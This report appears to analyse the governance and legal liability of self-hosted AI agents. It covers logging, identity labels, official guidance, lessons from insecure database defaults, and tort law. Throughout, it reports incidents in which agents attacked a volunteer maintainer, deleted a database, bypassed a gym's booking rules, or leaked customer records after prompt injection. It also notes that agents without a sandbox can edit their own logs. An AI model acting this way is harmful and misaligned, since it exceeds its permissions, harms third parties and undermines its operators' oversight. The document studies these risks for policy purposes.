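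Giving the agent its own accounts helps distinguish its actions from the developer's. If they share a database login, for example, the database's log cannot show which of them deleted a booking. That log is outside the agent's control. Logs on the agent's own machine are less reliable, because an agent without a sandbox may be able to edit them. The five countries' agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs.

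Thorough logging also puts customers' privacy at risk, because the transcripts contain their emails and each extra month of storage leaves more for a thief to find. The draft's 90-day limit is a compromise between protecting privacy and keeping transcripts for as long as it might take someone to discover a loss.

### Labels and contact details

Logs do little to help an injured person who doesn't know whose agent caused the harm. A label on the agent's account, messages or web requests could show that an agent is acting and give a way to reach the operator.

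Commercial practice is a poor model for disclosure by self-hosted agents. Staufer and colleagues studied 30 agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website use a public key to confirm where a request came from. OpenAI can do this because it runs the agent for all its users. For self-hosted agents, each operator would need a key, and some trusted body would have to link the keys to people.

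Amplifying's *OpenClaw Foundation*, an August 2026 entry in a tracker of 44 agents, reports no detectable signal for attributing public code on GitHub to OpenClaw. It is therefore unclear how much code OpenClaw agents have contributed, and projects cannot rely on a standard mark to identify changes those agents made.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering how to identify agents. In a February draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), it asked how organisations might identify agents and what information about them is essential. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes a plan to study logs that trace an action to the agent's identity and then to the human who delegated the permission. Shambaugh needed that link to a human. But the draft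 is about enterprises, which can keep a register of their agents, and a hobbyist's agent is not in any such register. The work is also at an early stage. In a conference session on 10 November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reported more than 600 formal responses to the draft, with the next steps still under discussion.

Open-source projects can set their own rules before a standard exists, because they decide whose work to accept. Matplotlib requires human involvement, but that rule gave Shambaugh no way to reach the person behind MJ Rathbun. A project could also require a named person for each agent-written change, who has read it and will answer questions. That person could use a pseudonym, as long as they read their messages and can stop the agent.

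Labels work mainly when operators are honest. An operator who wants to stay hidden can omit the label or give a contact address that nobody checks. A rule requiring labels would still help, because a project could reject unlabelled work without judging its quality or proving who wrote it. The rule would help less in a case like the gym's. A label on Andrew's requests might have alerted the booking company, but the person who lost their place would have learned about the label only if the company had told them.

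### Official guidance and the one-person business

Governments published a lot of advice on agents in 2026, mostly for larger organisations. The guidance from the five countries' agencies is for government, critical infrastructure and industry. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is also for organisations, and IMDA revised it after feedback from more than 60 companies. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) did include small and medium businesses among the intended readers of a shorter notice in July about the risks of increasingly capable agents.

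Singapore's Cyber Security Agency is unusual in giving individuals their own list of precautions. Its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) tells them to use an account with few privileges, keep passwords and personal information away from the agent, install only trusted skills, require approval for irreversible actions and update promptly. The list for organisations adds dedicated credentials, controls on outgoing connections, tests of the safeguards, and logs of who did what.

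The solo developer could reasonably pick either list. The individuals' list doesn't require a log, even though the agent handles other people's records and those people may later need to know what it did. IMDA's case study offers a better test, because it distinguishes between personal experiments, internal business use and agents that deal with customers. By that test, the developer belongs with the organisations however small the business is, since the harm to a customer doesn't depend on the number of employees.

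The official advice would have ruled out the original set-up. The five countries' agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. IMDA advises against running the open-source version of OpenClaw in core production systems or systems that handle sensitive data. Even the safer version in the draft record reads customers' bookings, so a strict reading of the advice would rule it out too. IMDA also advises against leaving an agent unsupervised for long periods, particularly if it can run commands. That is hard to reconcile with an agent meant to work overnight. Operators who find the advice incompatible with the product may ignore all of it, including the parts they could easily follow.

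One company example in IMDA's framework is simple enough for one person to copy. Dayos, a business software company, scored each type of IT request by how much damage a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the safest 60% of requests without an engineer. For the next 30%, it proposes fixes that an engineer must approve, and it doesn't touch the remaining 10%. A reviewer checks a sample of the automatic decisions every two weeks. A solo developer could sort an agent's tasks the same way in an afternoon, but would also have to act as the reviewer, and nobody else would notice if they skipped a check.

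### Whether small operators would read or write any of this

One objection is that hobbyists don't read documentation and won't keep records. The evidence is indirect but mostly supports this. Cruz's walk through the February set-up program showed how an operator could pass several warnings and still open the gateway with a one-letter password. Operators also have more to read now. OpenClaw's September overview lists 18 separate security pages, on topics from browser control to incident response. A warning on one of those pages shows that the information was available, but it is weak evidence that a typical operator knew it.

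More than half of the safety entries in the Index are empty, even though the makers of its 30 agents include some of the world's largest technology companies, so size does not fully explain the gaps. Companies with the staff to write documentation also omit it when nobody requires it, so a purely voluntary record would probably appeal most to operators who were already careful.

Operators would have much less work to do if the framework wrote most of the record. OpenClaw already stores the version, the model, the plugins, the permitted tools and the approved senders, and its security audit can produce machine-readable findings. OpenClaw could assemble these into a dated page and update it whenever a setting changed. The operator would still have to supply the agent's purpose, whose data it handles, and which person will answer for it, because the software cannot determine these. The set-up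 program already prompts every new operator to choose where the gateway should listen, and the maintainers could add prompts for these three items.

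## Lessons from databases, home devices and other self-hosted software

Agents are too new for anyone to know whether a better default or an extra prompt changes what operators do over several years. Older self-hosted software provides some evidence. The makers of several databases changed unsafe defaults on known dates, and scanning companies counted open servers before and after. In other cases, researchers randomly chose who would receive a warning and then checked who acted on it.

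### Changed defaults

MongoDB is a database program that many web developers install themselves. Early versions accepted connections from any network and required no password, so anyone who found such a server could read or erase its contents. A user reported the problem in February 2012. According to *It's the Data, Stupid!*, a 2015 post from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, the maintainers took more than two years to make the database accept connections only from the machine it ran on. They did not add a password. Shodan still found nearly 30,000 servers open to anyone, and 40% of the servers in its results ran a very old version.

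In January 2017, criminals wiped tens of thousands of open databases and left ransom notes in their place. Krebs on Security (2017) reported that almost nobody who paid got their files back, because rival gangs kept replacing each other's notes. At the end of the month, Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) counted about 56,000 MongoDB servers on the internet, half of them held to ransom. After a second wave later that year, Security Affairs' *MongoDB improves security amid new wave of ransom-attacks* put the researchers' running total at almost 76,000 compromised databases and reported that MongoDB was again tightening the security of its default installation. The earlier change had covered only the ready-made Linux packages, and version 3.6 extended it to every download.

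Nine years after the first wave of ransom attacks, Morag (2026), in *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back*, found more than 200,000 MongoDB servers visible on the internet, but only about 3,100 that anyone could access. Attackers had wiped 1,416 of these and left a ransom note.

The new default can explain only part of this fall. A scanner can't see a server that listens only on loopback, so most of the visible servers that keep strangers out probably do so because somebody set a password. The ransom attacks gave people a strong reason to set one, and also destroyed many databases that might otherwise have stayed open.

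People also share set-ups that remove safe defaults. Over three months, Morag found 763 ready-made container images that start MongoDB on every network address without a password. Two of the projects containing this set-up had more than 15,000 downloads each. A database started from such an image becomes public once the user also opens its port to the internet.

The developers of Redis, a program that keeps data in memory for fast access, tried to combine a safe default with an explanation. Early versions listened on every network address and needed no password. Redis's creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, thought that accepting connections only from the same machine by default would break most real set-ups and that inexperienced users would switch back. Newer versions therefore still listened on every address, but answered outside connections with an error message that explained the danger and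 listed ways to proceed, such as setting a password. Sanfilippo named this feature protected mode.

Around June 2018, Sanfilippo said he was disappointed with the results. Many servers running version 4.0, which had protected mode, were still open. Some people didn't know they had Redis because another program had installed it. Others used server images whose installation scripts turned protected mode off because it got in the way. He concluded that a default that users can easily disable may prevent some incidents without making them rare.

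The company behind Redis was more positive, crediting protected mode with a "drastic improvement" in *The Number of Unsecured Redis Servers Keeps Declining* (Haber, 2020). But the counts in that post rose from 9,916 to 17,443 in a year, then fell to just over 8,000. In October 2025, Wiz's *RediShell* reported that about 60,000 Redis servers had no login and that the official container image did not require one by default.

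The counts below include a scan by the security firm BinaryEdge, which SiliconANGLE's *Configuration problems leaking Big Data all over the Web* (2015) describes.

| Year | Open MongoDB servers | Open Redis servers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | More than 39,000 (SiliconANGLE) | 35,330 (SiliconANGLE) |
| 2017 | About 28,000 held to ransom (Rapid7) | 9,916 (Haber) |
| 2018 | No figure | 17,443 (Haber) |
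| 2020 | No figure | More than 8,000 (Haber) |
| 2025–26 | About 3,100 (Morag) | About 60,000 (Wiz) |

Different companies produced these figures by different methods, so small changes mean little. But over the decade, the MongoDB figure fell by more than 90% while the Redis figure rose. Both programs had gained a safer default, so something else must account for much of the difference. Containers may be part of the explanation, since Wiz found that 57% of cloud environments install Redis from a container image.

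The makers of memcached, another program for keeping data in memory, had an easier choice. In February 2018, attackers used open memcached servers to flood other people's websites. An attacker could send a short request with a forged return address, and the server would send a much longer reply to the victim (Böck, 2018, *memcached UDP amplification attacks*). This worked over UDP, a network protocol that doesn't confirm who sent a message. The maintainers switched UDP off by default within days. In their note on the change, they wrote that UDP had been much more popular years earlier and that they knew of few recent users (reproduced in Satchell, 2018, *New Active Exploit*).

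The operating system Ubuntu made the same change on 2 March. According to Launchpad's *memcached should disable UDP by default*, Ubuntu released it as a security update with instructions for turning UDP back on, so the new default could reach servers that were already running. BinaryEdge counted 118,000 open memcached servers in 2015, but measuring the effect of the change would require a comparable count from after March 2018.

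Of these three programs, memcached is the closest parallel to agents that harm strangers, because the website under attack had no connection with the server's owner. It was also the easiest to fix, since hardly anyone needed the feature. By contrast, running commands without a prompt is one of the main reasons people install OpenClaw.

### Slow upgrades and automatic updates

For *No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (2022), Karl, Musch and colleagues scanned the internet on 3 June 2021 for 18 programs that can give a visitor control of a server, and checked which copies had no login. They class Docker, Hadoop and Nomad as insecure by default, and 59 to 74% of the exposed copies of these programs had no login. For Kubernetes, which is secure by default, the figure was 0.1%.

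The gap suggests that defaults matter a great deal, but it probably exaggerates their effect. Many people may put Kubernetes on the internet deliberately, with a login, whereas someone who exposes a Hadoop server has more likely made a mistake. The percentages also cover only copies that were on the internet.

Jupyter Notebook, a program for writing and running code in a browser, allows a better comparison because its default changed. Since December 2016, it has generated a random password during installation. More than four years later, 313 of 9,549 exposed copies (3.3%) had no login. Karl and colleagues attribute 80% of these to very old versions, which made up less than 5% of all copies. But elsewhere in the paper they write that most of the open copies ran releases from shortly after the change. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but they suggest that some people never upgraded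 and others upgraded but removed the password.

The paper gives an example of how people removed the password. Users who could no longer open their notebooks asked for help on a programming forum, and the accepted answer gave steps for deleting the password, with a warning that this was "very unsafe". The question had more than 80,000 views. Karl and colleagues call changed defaults "effective, but slow".

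They also followed all 4,221 open installations for four weeks. By the end, more than half were still open, 1,823 had disappeared from the internet, and only 139 were still online but now protected. Attackers were much faster. When the researchers set up decoy copies of the 18 programs, attackers broke into seven, in one case within an hour.

WordPress, the most widely used software for running websites, removes part of this delay. Since 2013 it has by default installed minor updates, including security fixes, without waiting for the site's owner. In the 2021 scan, half of the website programs, most of them copies of WordPress, ran a version from May 2021 or later, which was at most about a month old. Half of the notebook programs ran a version from January 2020 or earlier. Automatic updates probably explain much of that difference, but the programs differ in other ways, and a business may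 also take better care of its public website than of a forgotten notebook.

An update can repair faulty code, but it usually doesn't change the owner's settings. Automatic updates would also be riskier for an agent than for a website, because any of OpenClaw's frequent releases could change how an agent performs a task its operator has already tested. WordPress at first installed only minor releases automatically. An agent framework could copy that approach if its maintainers published security fixes separately from new features.

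### The disputed flaw in Ray

Ray, developed by the company Anyscale, is a free framework for spreading AI and other computing work across a group of machines, called a cluster. Anyone who could reach an exposed cluster could run programs on it without logging in. Researchers reported this as a vulnerability in 2023, but Anyscale disagreed that it was one. In a statement quoted in Security Boulevard's *Hundreds of Clusters Attacked Due to Unpatched Flaw in Ray AI Framework* (2024), the company placed Ray's security boundary "outside of the Ray cluster" and told users to keep untrusted machines away. TechTarget reported that Anyscale had considered adding a login but feared that users would rely on it too much.

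By then, attackers were already using open clusters. SecurityWeek dates the first known attacks to September 2023, two months before the public disclosure, and reports hundreds of hacked clusters. *ShadowRay*, by Oligo Security, the company that discovered the campaign, refers to thousands of compromised servers. Both figures could be right, because a cluster usually contains several machines. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceutical organisations among the targets.

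Because of Anyscale's position, the public record of the flaw also carried the label "disputed", and Oligo found that most scanning tools therefore did not report it. A team could get a clean result from a security scan and still have an open cluster. OpenClaw's operators could overlook prompt injection in the same way, since the maintainers don't usually class it as a flaw.

Anyscale had some reason to fear false confidence. Thousands of people put Jupyter on the internet behind its new password, which is the kind of reliance Anyscale wanted to avoid. But strangers could get into only about 3% of those copies, so the password did much more good than a warning alone would have.

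Anyscale changed course in March 2024, when it released a tool for checking whether a cluster was exposed. It also planned to add a login to a future version of Ray. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022*, now links to a Ray page on authentication but still carries the "disputed" label. BeyondMachines' *Campaign dubbed ShadowRay 2.0 exploits unpatched Ray AI framework flaw* describes a later attack that turned exposed clusters into a self-spreading network for mining cryptocurrency.

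In 2023, Anyscale could reasonably have thought that its users understood the boundary, but after hundreds of break-ins it knew that many did not. A maintainer's statement that software is unsuitable for some use is strongest before many people start using it that way. By late 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers have had most of a year of evidence about how people use their software.

### Warnings and quarantine

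If defaults fail, someone can still tell the owner. Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed on 7 April 2014, let attackers read parts of the memory of servers that used a popular encryption library. About three weeks later, researchers scanned the internet, found 588,686 servers that were still vulnerable, and looked up an email contact for each network. They excluded embedded devices such as routers, more than half of the total, because their administrators often had no patch to install. That left 4,648 contacts.

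The researchers emailed a random half of the contacts on 28 April and the rest on 7 May. Within a day of the first emails, 20.6% of the notified group had started patching, compared with 10.8% of those still waiting. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%. The second group caught up once it had received the email, and both levelled off at around 57%. A contact counted as having started if it had patched even one server on its list.

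Patching alone was also not enough. Heartbleed could reveal a server's private key, which an attacker could use to impersonate the site, so experts advised owners to replace their keys and certificates as well. Of the vulnerable popular websites, 73% patched within about a month, but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of those that did, 14% kept using the old key, so the new certificate gave them no added protection. An operator whose agent leaks a password may well make the same mistake by updating the software but not changing the password.

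The Heartbleed emails went to network administrators, many of whom handle such reports as part of their work. Researchers later tried telephone calls and social media as well as email in an experiment covering more than 24,000 web domains. They wanted to know why earlier campaigns had helped a significant fraction of recipients but left the vast majority of systems unpatched.

In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested warnings on households whose devices were infected with Mirai. This malicious software took over cameras, storage drives and other connected devices, often by trying factory-set passwords, and used them to attack websites. An infected device usually kept working, so its owner had little reason to notice. The researchers worked with a European internet provider that received daily reports of infected customers.

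Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 of these customers to three groups. One group received an email. The provider quarantined another group by blocking all but 41 websites and showing customers a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. These customers could restore their connection by describing what they had done in a form. The control group received no notification for 14 days.

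| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |

Emailing customers made no measurable difference. Quarantining them did, but each group had only about 40 people, so the gap between 74% clean in the control group and 92% in the quarantined group amounts to only a handful of customers. The difference in speed is clearer evidence that quarantine worked. After five days, 88% of the quarantined group were clean, compared with 60% of the control group and 55% of those who got an email.

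The control group's 74% needs explaining, because nobody had told these customers anything. Mirai exists only in a device's temporary memory, so turning the device off removes it. But the device remains vulnerable, and in laboratory tests Mirai reinfected such devices within minutes. On the provider's network, however, only five of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier became infected again over the next five months. Çetin and colleagues looked for a satisfactory explanation for the low reinfection rate but found none. Customers' expertise was apparently not the reason, since many had tried to clean an infected camera by running antivirus software on their PCs.

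Business customers, whom the provider never warned, did worse. Fewer than 60% of their connections were clean after two weeks, perhaps because firms switch their equipment off less often. A persistent agent is also likely to be left on, since its operator wants it to run continuously.

Emailing the operator of a harmful agent may therefore achieve little, particularly if the agent reads the inbox. Cutting the agent off would probably work better. The hosting company can shut down a rented server, and the model provider can suspend the account through which the agent calls its model. Neither has an obvious incentive to do so, because a company that cuts off a paying customer has to handle the complaints, while the benefit goes mostly to strangers. Noroozian's *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* describes quarantine as effective but costly for internet providers, and Çetin and colleagues doubt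 that it will be widely adopted because of that cost.

A provider's suspension can also fail to stop an agent. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models and could have continued after losing one of them. An operator who runs a model on their own computer does not depend on a provider. A wrongful suspension might also leave a small firm's customers without answers for days, whereas a household in the Mirai trial could restore its own connection by submitting a form.

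### Duties on Wi-Fi owners and device makers

Germany tried making individuals responsible for securing their home Wi-Fi. In May 2010, the Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which someone had illegally shared a song through a man's home Wi-Fi while he was on holiday. The court did not treat the man as the infringer, so he owed no damages. But it held him responsible for enabling the infringement because he had kept the router's factory security settings instead of choosing a sufficiently long password of his own. The copyright holder could therefore obtain a court order against him and recover the cost of a warning letter.

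A private person only had to use the security that was customary when they bought the router, and did not have to keep up with later technology. In November 2016, the same court found that an owner could keep a factory password if the manufacturer had given each router a different one. A better default from the manufacturer therefore reduced the owner's duty.

The approach caused trouble for people who wanted to share their connection. Tobias McFadden, who sold lighting and sound equipment near Munich, offered open Wi-Fi to attract customers, and Sony Music pursued him after somebody used it to share music. In September 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a business owed no damages for what its visitors did. A national court could still order it to protect the network with a password and require people to identify themselves to get the password.

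In October 2017, Germany abolished this liability for Wi-Fi providers. The government blamed the fear of legal costs for the shortage of public Wi-Fi. Under the new law, copyright holders could ask for particular content to be blocked, but authorities could not force a provider to use a password. Seven years of liability had given owners a clear reason to lock their networks, including cafés and hotels that would have preferred to leave them open. A strict duty on operators of agents could similarly discourage careful hobbyists along with careless ones. But the case for an equally broad exemption is weaker because the possible harm is greater, since deleting a customer database is more serious than illegally sharing a song.

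Since 29 April 2024, the United Kingdom has required manufacturers of consumer connected devices to give each unit its own password or have the buyer choose one. They must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Mirai's list of factory passwords would not open these new devices, even if their owners change nothing. The rules do not fix devices sold earlier, many of which will stay in use for years, as old copies of Jupyter did.

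This kind of rule suits a company that sells a finished product. The British law applies to physical devices, so it does not cover a framework that someone downloads for free. The rule also depends on a single manufacturer choosing the device's default settings. With OpenClaw, a hosting company's template or a stranger's container image may replace the maintainers' defaults.

### How far the comparison holds

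Most of these measures keep intruders out of a machine or remove them from it. Unlike an exposed database, which does nothing until somebody connects to it, an agent can cause damage when nobody has attacked it. Keeping intruders out would not have saved Yue's emails or the PocketOS database.

An outsider can also check whether a database is in a safe state, because it either demands a password or does not. Researchers could therefore draw up lists of people to warn. A scan cannot show whether an agent has too much access, because that depends on the agent's task and on whose data it handles. Permission to delete bookings might be reasonable for an agent that manages cancellations but reckless for one that answers questions.

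Restarting an agent is a weaker remedy than restarting a device infected with Mirai. The agent keeps its memory and instruction files, so a hostile instruction in them will remain after the restart, and the operator has to find and remove it.

The older cases also usually involved another wrongdoer. Someone else shared the song, wiped the database or forged the memcached request, and the owner was at fault for making it easy. No other wrongdoer was involved when Andrew's agent cancelled a stranger's place at the gym. Andrew had started the agent and given it the task, and he stood to gain from the result. The case for holding an operator responsible is therefore stronger than it was for the owner of an open Wi-Fi network, even if the operator knew no more about the technology.

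The comparison holds best for how people treat protections that get in their way. Redis users turned off protected mode and Jupyter users deleted the password, much as users of coding agents turn on automatic approval to avoid the prompts. If OpenClaw's maintainers made every command wait for confirmation, many operators would probably turn the setting off, and popular installation templates would turn it off for others. The memcached change met little resistance because it removed a feature that few people used.

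Some defaults for agents could be nearly as painless. A delay before permanent deletion, such as the one Railway added after the PocketOS incident, rarely interferes with ordinary work. It helps whether an attacker sent the command, the operator worded a request badly or the model made a mistake. It does not protect against harm that nobody can undo, such as a leaked customer record or a personal attack that people have already read.

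## When the operator is liable under general law

Where no statute on AI applies, a court would judge an operator mainly under tort law, which covers civil wrongs for which an injured person can claim compensation. In the United States and England, judges developed most of this law case by case, so a court would compare an agent with the employees, tools and animals for which people are already held responsible. The lawsuits of 2026 over autonomous agents involve large companies, but some of the reasoning also applies to a person running one agent on a home computer.

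### The agent as a tool

A court cannot order an AI agent to pay damages, because software is not a legal person and owns nothing. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of American case law that judges often rely on, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, and a program cannot agree to anything. On this view, OpenClaw is the operator's tool however independently it behaves, and an unexpected malfunction has the same legal consequences as it would with any other tool.

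In 2024, Air Canada denied that it was responsible for wrong information the chatbot on its website had given a passenger about bereavement fares. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called that argument "remarkable" and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages.

A stranger harmed by a self-hosted agent can sue its operator, who is a legal person and chose to run the tool. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, wrote that nobody is sure who is liable when an agent breaks into a company without human instructions, which overstates the uncertainty for self-hosted agents. The harder question is how much fault the stranger must prove. Someone whose ladder falls on a passer-by normally pays damages only if they were careless with it. Classing the agent as a tool prevents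 the operator from blaming the AI, but it doesn't establish that the operator did anything wrong.

Some scholars would therefore apply vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for wrongs an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer took every care. Anat Lior argued for this in 2020, treating the AI system as the agent and the person who uses it as the principal. The person who gains from delegating a task would then also pay when it goes badly. A victim would not have to find out which setting the operator got wrong, which matters when the operator holds all the logs.

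The main objection to applying vicarious liability to AI agents is that it transfers responsibility for a wrong that somebody has already committed. An employee who carelessly runs over a pedestrian has breached the standard for human drivers. A program has no duties and cannot be careless, so a court would first have to invent a standard for it. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggested in 2024 that the law should hold the people and companies behind AI programs to objective standards of conduct, because the programs lack intentions.

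Vicarious liability could also help operators, because employers generally escape it when an employee is pursuing their own business rather than the employer's. If the law treated agents like employees, MJ Rathbun's operator could argue that attacking a volunteer lay outside the job of fixing bugs. That argument is unavailable if the agent is only a tool. English courts confine the doctrine to employment and closely similar relationships, and part of its justification is that a business can spread losses through prices and insurance. That reasoning applies better to the solo developer than to a hobbyist.

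### Which losses a negligence claim can reach

A claim in negligence has four elements. The operator must have owed the injured person a duty of care and breached it by acting less carefully than a reasonable person would have. The breach must have caused the loss, and the loss must be of a kind that the courts compensate.

Duty is easiest to establish when someone's own conduct foreseeably injures a person or damages property. Agents mostly cause other losses, such as missed bookings, wasted hours and leaked records. Courts in both countries recognise no general duty to avoid causing pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. In *Spartan Steel* (1973), a contractor cut the power to an English factory. The Court of Appeal let the factory recover for the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not for the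 batches it couldn't process during the power cut. In 2019, the Supreme Court of California similarly refused to let local businesses recover income they lost when a large gas leak drove residents away.

The solo developer's customers can avoid this rule by suing on their contracts with the developer. Their own clients have no contract with the developer, so a client whose paid booking the agent cancels would have to sue the developer in negligence. That claim would probably fail because the client's lost income is pure economic loss, unless the developer had taken on a responsibility to that client. The client would otherwise have to complain to the business that took the booking.

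A deleted database might count as damaged property, which would avoid the problem, but courts have disagreed about this. A federal court in Arizona treated lost data as physical damage in 2000, while the federal appeals court in Virginia decided in 2003 that data is not tangible property. Both cases concerned insurance policies, so neither settles the matter for negligence. In 2014 the English Court of Appeal held that a person cannot physically possess an electronic database.

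Prompt injection also complicates liability, because the immediate wrongdoer is a criminal. English law imposes no general duty to stop strangers from causing harm. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), the owners of an empty cinema were not liable when vandals set it alight and the fire spread to neighbouring buildings, because they had no reason to expect a fire. The law makes exceptions for people who create the danger or control the wrongdoer. American courts are more willing to find negligence when a person's conduct foreseeably gives someone else the opportunity to do harm.

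The solo developer may or may not be liable for the theft of their customer records. In a 2021 case, the High Court in London rejected claims for negligence and misuse of private information against a retailer whose systems hackers had entered, partly because the retailer had not itself disclosed anything. The developer's agent does disclose the records, by sending them after it reads the attacker's email. If the agent is the developer's tool, a customer could argue that the developer sent them. The developer could reply that they are not responsible for what a hijacked tool does. Pennsylvania's highest court took a broader view of duty in 2018, holding that an employer who stored employees' data on an internet-connected system had to protect it with reasonable care, and that the economic-loss rule did not bar the employees' claim.

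The harm must also be foreseeable, although its exact course need not be. It was easy to predict that an agent with permission to change bookings might change the wrong ones, and a court would probably describe the risk in those general terms, even though nobody could have predicted that a model would leave out the word "unpaid" on a particular day. MJ Rathbun's operator has a better argument that the harm was unforeseeable, because few people in early February 2026 would have expected a bug-fixing agent to research a volunteer and attack him. The publicity about the case weakens that argument for anyone who runs a similar agent now.

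To prove causation, the claimant must show that reasonable care would probably have prevented the loss, which is hard without the operator's logs. The agent's own "decision" should not relieve the operator, because the agent is a tool and not a person whose free and deliberate act can break the legal chain between carelessness and harm. If the gym's or a hosting company's software was also badly designed, a court can find that both parties contributed to the loss.

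Many losses, such as a lost place in an exercise class, will be too small to justify a court fee. Others will be of a kind the law seldom compensates. In either country, ordinary distress without injury seldom supports a negligence claim.

### Reasonable care for a hobbyist

The American judge Learned Hand expressed the standard of care as an inequality in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. If P is the probability of an accident, L the size of the loss and B the burden of the precaution, omitting the precaution is negligent when

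B < P × L.

Suppose the solo developer could prevent a $50,000 loss by setting up a read-only database account, which would take two hours and cost $200 in total. Dividing the cost of the precaution (B) by the loss (L) gives 0.004, so the developer should take the precaution if the chance of the accident while the account is in use exceeds 0.4%. If the restriction also causes $1,800 worth of inconvenience, because a person has to make every cancellation by hand, the threshold rises to 4%. Nobody knows the true probability, and judges rarely do this calculation, but the formula explains why a claimant's best argument is usually that the operator omitted a cheap safeguard.

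English judges weigh the same considerations without a formula. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball injured a woman on a road outside the ground. Balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords found no negligence. An operator whose agent reads mail from strangers and has a production password would struggle to argue that the danger was that remote.

Accepting the default settings is some evidence of care, since the maintainers presumably considered them suitable for ordinary use, but it is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried such radios, but the court still found the owner at fault, reasoning that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt sensible precautions. An OpenClaw operator could likewise be found careless for doing what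 thousands of others do, and the maintainers' published warnings make that finding more likely.

A court must judge operators by what people could reasonably have known at the time. In 1947, an anaesthetic became contaminated through invisible cracks in its glass containers. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the English Court of Appeal found no negligence because doctors in 1947 did not know about the risk. By this test, operators whose reverse proxies gave strangers access before the January fix were probably not careless. Incident reports and government guidance do not bind individuals, but a claimant can use them to show that a danger had become well known.

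A hobbyist cannot avoid liability by saying that they did their best. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer whose haystack caught fire said that he had used his best judgement, but the court held him to the judgement of a person of ordinary prudence. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the court went further and required a learner driver to meet the standard of a competent driver.

*Wells v Cooper* (1958) is closer to the hobbyist's position and more lenient. A householder had fitted a door handle that came off in a visitor's hand, and the visitor fell. The Court of Appeal asked how carefully a reasonably competent carpenter would do that small job at home. It did not require the skill of a professional working under contract, and the householder won. The standard therefore depends on the task. Someone whose agent sorts their own photographs need not take professional security measures. The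 solo developer's agent handles other people's records, so a court would ask what a reasonably competent person does before giving an agent access to them. American courts also take account of a person's superior knowledge, so an AI safety researcher such as Yue might have to take precautions that a beginner would not.

### Animals, dangerous activities and French law

Under strict liability, the claimant would not have to prove carelessness. Some writers compare agents to animals, which also act without instructions and in ways their keepers cannot fully predict. At common law, the keeper of a wild animal is liable for the harm it does, even if the keeper took every care. The keeper of a domestic animal is liable without proof of carelessness if they knew the animal was unusually dangerous. England's Animals Act 1971 is similar. By analogy, Andrew would be liable for the agent's conduct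 from the moment he learned that it had bypassed one of the gym's rules.

The comparison is limited because a new model can change an agent's behaviour overnight, which makes past incidents less reliable evidence than a bite is of the same dog's future behaviour. The rules on animals also developed mainly for physical injury, which a software agent seldom causes directly. Supporters could answer that thousands of agents running the same model provide much better evidence of a dangerous tendency than one dog. But courts already consider known tendencies when deciding negligence, so the analogy adds most where the operator knew of the danger and took reasonable precautions.

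American courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and must not be in common use. Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts treat the training and deployment of the most advanced AI systems this way. A personal AI assistant that answers email fits the rule poorly. Operators can't fully prevent prompt injection through care, which favours strict liability, but the typical harm isn't physical, and agents are becoming common. The English equivalent is narrower, covering dangerous things that escape from someone's land during an extraordinary use of it.

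France has a rule much more favourable to victims. Under article 1242 of its Civil Code, a person is liable for damage done by a thing in their keeping, and the victim need not prove carelessness. In 1941 the Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, defined the keeper as the person with the use, direction and control of the thing. It held that the owner of a stolen car was not liable, because the thief had taken over all three. An operator would normally be the keeper of their own agent. After a prompt injection, they could argue that, like the car's owner, they had lost control to someone else, though they had left the agent running and able to take instructions from incoming email.

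French courts have sometimes divided the keeping of a thing between two parties. After oxygen cylinders exploded in the 1950s, the Cour de cassation accepted that the manufacturer might remain responsible for their internal structure while the carrier answered for how it handled them. A similar split could leave operators responsible for an agent's permissions and someone else for the model. Whether software counts as a "thing" is unsettled, since it has no physical form. French law also has no general bar on recovering pure economic loss, so a claimant who could show a real loss from a cancelled booking would face one fewer obstacle than in England.

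### Defamation and MJ Rathbun

Scott Shambaugh's best claim would probably be defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Defamation avoids the limits on recovering economic loss, and courts have long dealt with people who publish words they did not write. A made-up claim in the post about something Shambaugh did could be defamatory, but an insult or speculation about his motives may count as opinion, which the law protects more strongly.

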